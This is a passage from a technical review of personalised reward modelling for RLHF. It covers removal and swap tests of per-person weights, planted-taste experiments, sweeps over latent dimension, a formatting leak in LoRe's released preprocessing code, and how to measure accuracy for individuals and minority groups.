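r_i(x, y) = ⟨w̄ + δ_i, φ(x, y)⟩.

Setting every δ_i to zero leaves a pooled score with the same features. The 0.07-percentage-point change in held-out accuracy on Community Alignment mentioned earlier is an average over d = 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20, with five random seeds for each and a standard deviation of 0.19. Too strong a penalty on δ_i could have suppressed real tastes, but none of the nine strengths tested, including zero, produced a gain. Restricting the test to the 37 people with at least 250 labels didn't produce one either.

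Next, they fitted the features and w̄ on 140 people, froze both, and learned a δ_i for each of 60 new people.

| Labels from each new person | Shared weights only | With personal terms | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 |

The losses at five and ten labels suggest that the penalty was too light, since a strong enough penalty would have kept δ_i near zero and matched the shared weights. Developers should tune the penalty for the number of labels a new person will provide.

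Swapping, or scoring one person's labels with another person's weights, measures something slightly different from removal. Personal terms contain both taste and noise, and their effects can cancel out in the removal test.

| Effect of removing δ_i | Effect of using someone else's δ_i | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | The terms capture individual tastes |
| Accuracy falls | No change | The terms improve everyone's score in the same way |
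| No change | Accuracy falls | The terms capture tastes, but noise cancels the benefit |
| No change | No change | The terms add nothing that the test can detect |

The real data fit the last row. Eldagla and colleagues varied d only on Community Alignment, but they ran the swap test on PRISM too. On both data sets, a person's own direction did no better than another person's.

Designs like VPL, in which an encoder computes the latent vector from a person's labels, have no δ_i to remove. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suggests reversing all of a person's labels, to simulate someone with the opposite tastes, and checking whether the latent vector changes. In some VPL runs, the latent vector carried no information about the person, and the reward network ignored it. The paper suggests this happens because noisy labels are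 hard to compress and because the network can already predict well from the prompt and responses. A developer who sees no benefit from a wider latent vector should rule out this failure before concluding that people's tastes are alike.

### Planting a known signal

When removal and swapping have no effect, either the data contain no usable individual tastes or the method cannot find them. A developer can test the method on data with known tastes. Eldagla and colleagues did this with their 60 artificial annotators, who like some of ten concepts, such as formatting, and dislike others. The annotators all judged the same pool of 1,200 responses to 60 prompts and disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs, so no single score could match all their choices well.

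| Reward direction used to predict | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ready-made reward model | 48% |
| One direction fitted to everyone | 52% |
| Another person's fitted direction | 58% |
| The person's own fitted direction | 91% |
| The person's true direction | 100% |

Accuracy stopped improving at d = 4, although there were ten concepts. The concepts overlap, and a few combinations of them account for most choices. In related runs that varied how much the artificial annotators' tastes differed, about half of the fitted directions were closer to another annotator's true direction than to the correct annotator's. High accuracy therefore does not mean that a model has identified each annotator's tastes.

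The taste was planted in PRISM by dividing people into two groups, choosing a direction in the feature space, and changing the responses' features so that one group always preferred the response further along that direction and the other always preferred the one less far along. Each person's own direction then predicted 88% of labels, while a single shared direction predicted 57%.

This planted taste was very strong. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the component of a feature difference along a random direction is typically 1/64 of its length. The weakest signal the team planted was half the median length, about 32 times the typical component. The test shows that PRISM has enough labels to reveal a strong taste that divides people into two camps, but it provides little evidence about whether the labels could reveal a weaker one.

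Another limitation is that the team defined its planted tastes in terms of the model's own features, so the features could express those tastes whether or not they can express what real people care about. A developer could avoid this by basing the planted tastes on properties of the text. For example, they could relabel 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the annotators' labels so that half the annotators prefer the shorter response and half the longer one. The smallest share at which the swap test finds a difference shows how weak a taste the whole procedure can detect.

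### What sweeps over d have found

In the PReF sweep mentioned earlier, which used simulated annotators and 40 labels per new person, accuracy on PRISM prompts levelled off at six basis functions. The singular values of the label table, which measure the strength of its main patterns, levelled off at about the same point. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest using this elbow to choose d without a full sweep.

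The elbow in the singular values is a reasonable starting point when many people judge the same pairs, but it can be hard to locate because label noise and missing entries also produce singular values. A developer can estimate how large these are by reversing each label with probability 50% and repeating the decomposition. Only singular values above the largest one from the randomised table are evidence of a real pattern, and one of those patterns may be the consensus that a pooled score already captures.

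Two other sweeps used real labels. VRF's accuracy on PRISM peaked at d = 12 and declined slightly after that. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) introduces meta reward modelling, which learns shared starting weights and then adapts them to each person with one gradient step on that person's labels. The method's accuracy rose slightly from d = 1 to d = 2 and then stayed level.

| Method | Annotators | Result of the sweep |
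|---|---|---|
| PReF | Simulated, with PRISM prompts | Little gain beyond 6 |
| VRF | Simulated, from ten reward models (PersonalLLM) | Best at 8 |
| VRF | Real, PRISM | Best at 12 |
| VRF | Real, TL;DR | Best at 8 |
| Meta reward modelling | Real | Slight gain from 1 to 2, then flat |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | Real, Community Alignment | Personal terms add nothing at any d from 1 to 20 |

On PRISM, the size of the gains is more informative than the differences in where accuracy peaks. Meta reward modelling scored between 64.9% and 65.3%, depending on the underlying reward model, compared with 64.4% for a pooled score. On real labels, the choice between two and twelve dimensions therefore changes accuracy by at most one or two percentage points. On PersonalLLM, the best d was smaller than the number of reward models that produced the preferences, which was ten. The best d was also below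 ten in the test with ten planted concepts.

### The formatting fault in LoRe's code

The 71.0% that Bose and colleagues published for LoRe on PRISM is the main exception to these small gains. While trying to reproduce it, Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in the released preprocessing code, which stored each chosen response as text but each rejected response as a list. The rejected responses reached the language model with the list's brackets and quotation marks still in them, so a model could identify the preferred response by its lack of brackets.

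The test pairs had the same fault, so holding out data did not expose it. With the released code, LoRe's held-out accuracy was about 98%. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses identically, it fell to about 59%, no better than the ready-made reward model. The fault also made it impossible to learn anything about d, because all the basis functions converged on the direction that detects the formatting. The team also corrected the regularisation, which had pulled the basis towards an internal part of the network instead of the pretrained reward.

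The published 71.0% is far below 98%, so the fault may have affected the original runs differently. According to Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe's developers attribute the difference in accuracy to the preprocessing. Other teams' results for LoRe on PRISM are also much lower.

| Study | Pooled score | LoRe |
|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 62.5% | 71.0% |
| *One Adapts to Any* | 64.4% | 63.0% |
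| *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* | 60.1% | 60.0% |

An accuracy of 98% should raise suspicion by itself. For any model to predict 98% of labels, people who judged the same pairs again would have to give the same answer at least 96% of the time, but they did so only 68% of the time in the repeat test described earlier. The swap test would also have raised suspicion, because brackets identify the preferred response equally well with anyone's weights. A third check is to predict labels from superficial properties alone. On Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that word count predicted 50.8% of held-out labels, so length did not reveal the labels.

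### Why the studies disagree about personalisation

PReF benefited from six dimensions on PRISM prompts, while Reward Basis Decomposition found no benefit from personal terms on real PRISM labels. This is most likely because PReF's annotators were simulated. GPT-4o read a participant's profile and chose the response the participant would probably prefer. Because the profile stayed the same for every choice, the simulated tastes were stable. Shenfeld and colleagues also selected controversial prompts and had a language model rewrite one response in each pair to suit a randomly chosen participant, so the responses differed in ways connected to the profiles.

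The VRF results support this explanation because they come from one method and one base model. VRF beat the pooled score by 4.9 points on PersonalLLM's most diverse simulated people, but by only 1.7 on PRISM. New people had nine or ten labels in both cases, so the number of labels alone cannot explain the difference. However, the simulated people never make mistakes, and each pair contains their highest- and lowest-scoring responses, so every label is more informative than a real one.

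Weak tastes could still go undetected when each person has few labels. By the earlier approximation, the variance of predicted reward differences for someone with q labels is at least about 4d/q. In Community Alignment, a typical person in the sample used by Eldagla and colleagues had 225 labels, about 135 of them for training. With eight features, the standard error would be about 0.5, enough to move a 50% preference to 62%. Without regularisation, personal weights would help only if people's tastes shifted reward differences by more than this. Regularisation reduces the harm from noisy weights, but the gain from modelling weaker tastes would be small.

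Frozen features are another possible cause. Eldagla and colleagues used features from a reward model trained to predict what people in general prefer, so those features may have lost information about how people differ. The VRF study fine-tuned the whole network, and replacing its 0.6-billion-parameter base with an 8-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on PRISM by only 0.7 points. In the main comparison, two other personalised designs with fine-tuned features, LoRe and PAL, scored 60.0% and 60.8%, against 60.1% for the pooled score. Frozen features are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But all these models started from features learned without annotator identities, and a few labels per person may not be enough to learn new features.

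Finally, real individual differences may be weak, or may depend on the topic, as in the earlier example about hiccups and history. The evidence from PRISM and Community Alignment in their current form favours a pooled score or a very small d, but it does not show that the participants want the same things from a chatbot.

### Contested pairs and top choices

Average accuracy can hide a useful gain when nearly everyone prefers the same answer on most test pairs. Suppose annotators agree on 80% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. If a pooled score correctly predicts 50% of labels on the contested pairs and a personal model predicts 60%, overall accuracy rises by only two points. Reporting accuracy on the contested pairs separately shows the full ten-point gain.

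The developer should decide which pairs are contested without using the label being predicted, because selecting the labels on which a person disagrees with the majority would guarantee that the pooled score fails. This method requires several annotators per pair, which part of Community Alignment has but PRISM does not. When each pair has one annotator, the developer can compare the personal and pooled models on the pairs where they predict different winners. If they differ on 10% of pairs and the personal model is right on 55% of those, its overall accuracy is one percentage point higher than the pooled model's.

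Rank correlation is a common measure when annotators have ranked several responses. One version, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so an accuracy of 65% on all pairs corresponds to τ = 0.3. It weights errors at the top and bottom equally. If someone ranks four responses A, B, C, D, predicting B, A, C, D and predicting A, B, D, C both give τ = 0.67, but only the second gets the favourite right, which matters for a system that generates several responses and shows the best one.

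*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) measured both pair accuracy and how often the right response ranked first, for 24 reward models and scoring methods. Each of its 1,097 tasks has four responses in different styles and a version of the prompt written to suit each one. The prompt states the preference, so this is not a test of annotators' weights. A leading model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, ordered 70% of pairs correctly but ranked the right response first only 49% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. On chat prompts, two ways of scoring responses with the same Qwen model had identical pair accuracy, 60.75%, but ranked the right response first 37% and 41% of the time. Models with different values of d could likewise have equal pair accuracy but differ in how often they rank the right response first.

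### Accuracy for each person

A model with good average accuracy may be inaccurate for some annotators, but identifying them takes many labels from each. If a model's true accuracy for an annotator is a, the standard error of the accuracy measured on n independent test labels is √(a(1 − a)/n). For a = 65%, the standard error is about 9.5 percentage points with 25 labels and 4.8 with 100.

| Test labels from one person | Standard error | Range that contains about 95% of results |
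|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.12 | 41% to 89% |
| 45 | 0.07 | 51% to 79% |
| 225 | 0.03 | 59% to 71% |

In the data used by Eldagla and colleagues, the median PRISM participant has 15 held-out labels. A typical Community Alignment participant has about 45, out of 225 labels in total. With so few held-out labels per person, neither data set can reliably show that a model works for one person and not for another, unless the difference is very large.

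Lists of the worst-served people are especially misleading. *One Adapts to Any* reports accuracy on PRISM for the people whom the model predicts worst, and its training method gives extra weight to people with high losses. The last column of the table shows what chance alone would produce if the model were 65% accurate for everyone and each person had ten test labels. The VRF study had about nine test labels per person on PRISM.

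| New people included | Reported accuracy | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 37.9% | 37.4% |
| Worst 20% | 43.9% | 43.7% |
| Worst 50% | 53.2% | 52.8% |

The agreement is close enough that most of these people may just have had unlucky test labels. To check, a developer can split each person's test labels into two halves and see whether people with low accuracy on one half also have low accuracy on the other. If accuracy on the two halves is uncorrelated across people, the developer has found no lasting differences between them.

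### A small group that needs its own dimension

Combining labels across a group makes a model's accuracy on that group much easier to measure. Suppose 950 of 1,000 annotators share one set of preferences, and the other 50 have the opposite preference on half of the pairs. Each annotator's labels contradict their own preferences 20% of the time. A model with one dimension that follows the majority predicts 80% of the majority's labels and 50% of the minority's. A second dimension can represent the minority's preferences, but suppose the extra weight each annotator needs adds noise that lowers accuracy for the majority by two points.

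| | Majority, 950 people | Minority, 50 people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | 80% | 50% | 78.5% |
| d = 2 | 78% | 78% | 78.0% |

A developer who picks d by average accuracy will choose one dimension. The resulting model is two points more accurate for most people but no better than chance for the minority.

The problem would be hard to see in individual results. With d = 1 and 15 test labels per person, about 42 of the 50 minority members would have nine or fewer correct predictions, but so would about 58 majority members. The minority as a group has 750 test labels, so the standard error of its accuracy is only 1.8 points and the 30-point gap is obvious.

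The elbow in the singular values could also miss this group. If all 1,000 people labelled the same 500 pairs, the minority's pattern would have a singular value of about 95, above the noise, which reaches about 43. With only 3% of the labels present, as in PReF's simulated version of PRISM, the pattern's singular value would fall to about 3, below the noise at about 9.

To find such groups, the developer has to define them without using the test labels. The developer could start with country, language, stated values, or clusters of weights fitted to the training labels. When many groups are checked, a few will score low by chance, so a surprising result needs to be confirmed on fresh labels from the same group.

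Accepting lower average accuracy for the sake of a minority is a decision about whom the model should serve, and a developer should make it before running the sweep. The developer could set a minimum accuracy for every group above a certain size and choose the smallest d that meets it. In the example, any minimum between 50% and 78% would require the second dimension. A penalty that keeps a person's weight on that dimension near zero, unless their labels clearly support a larger weight, would reduce the majority's loss of accuracy.
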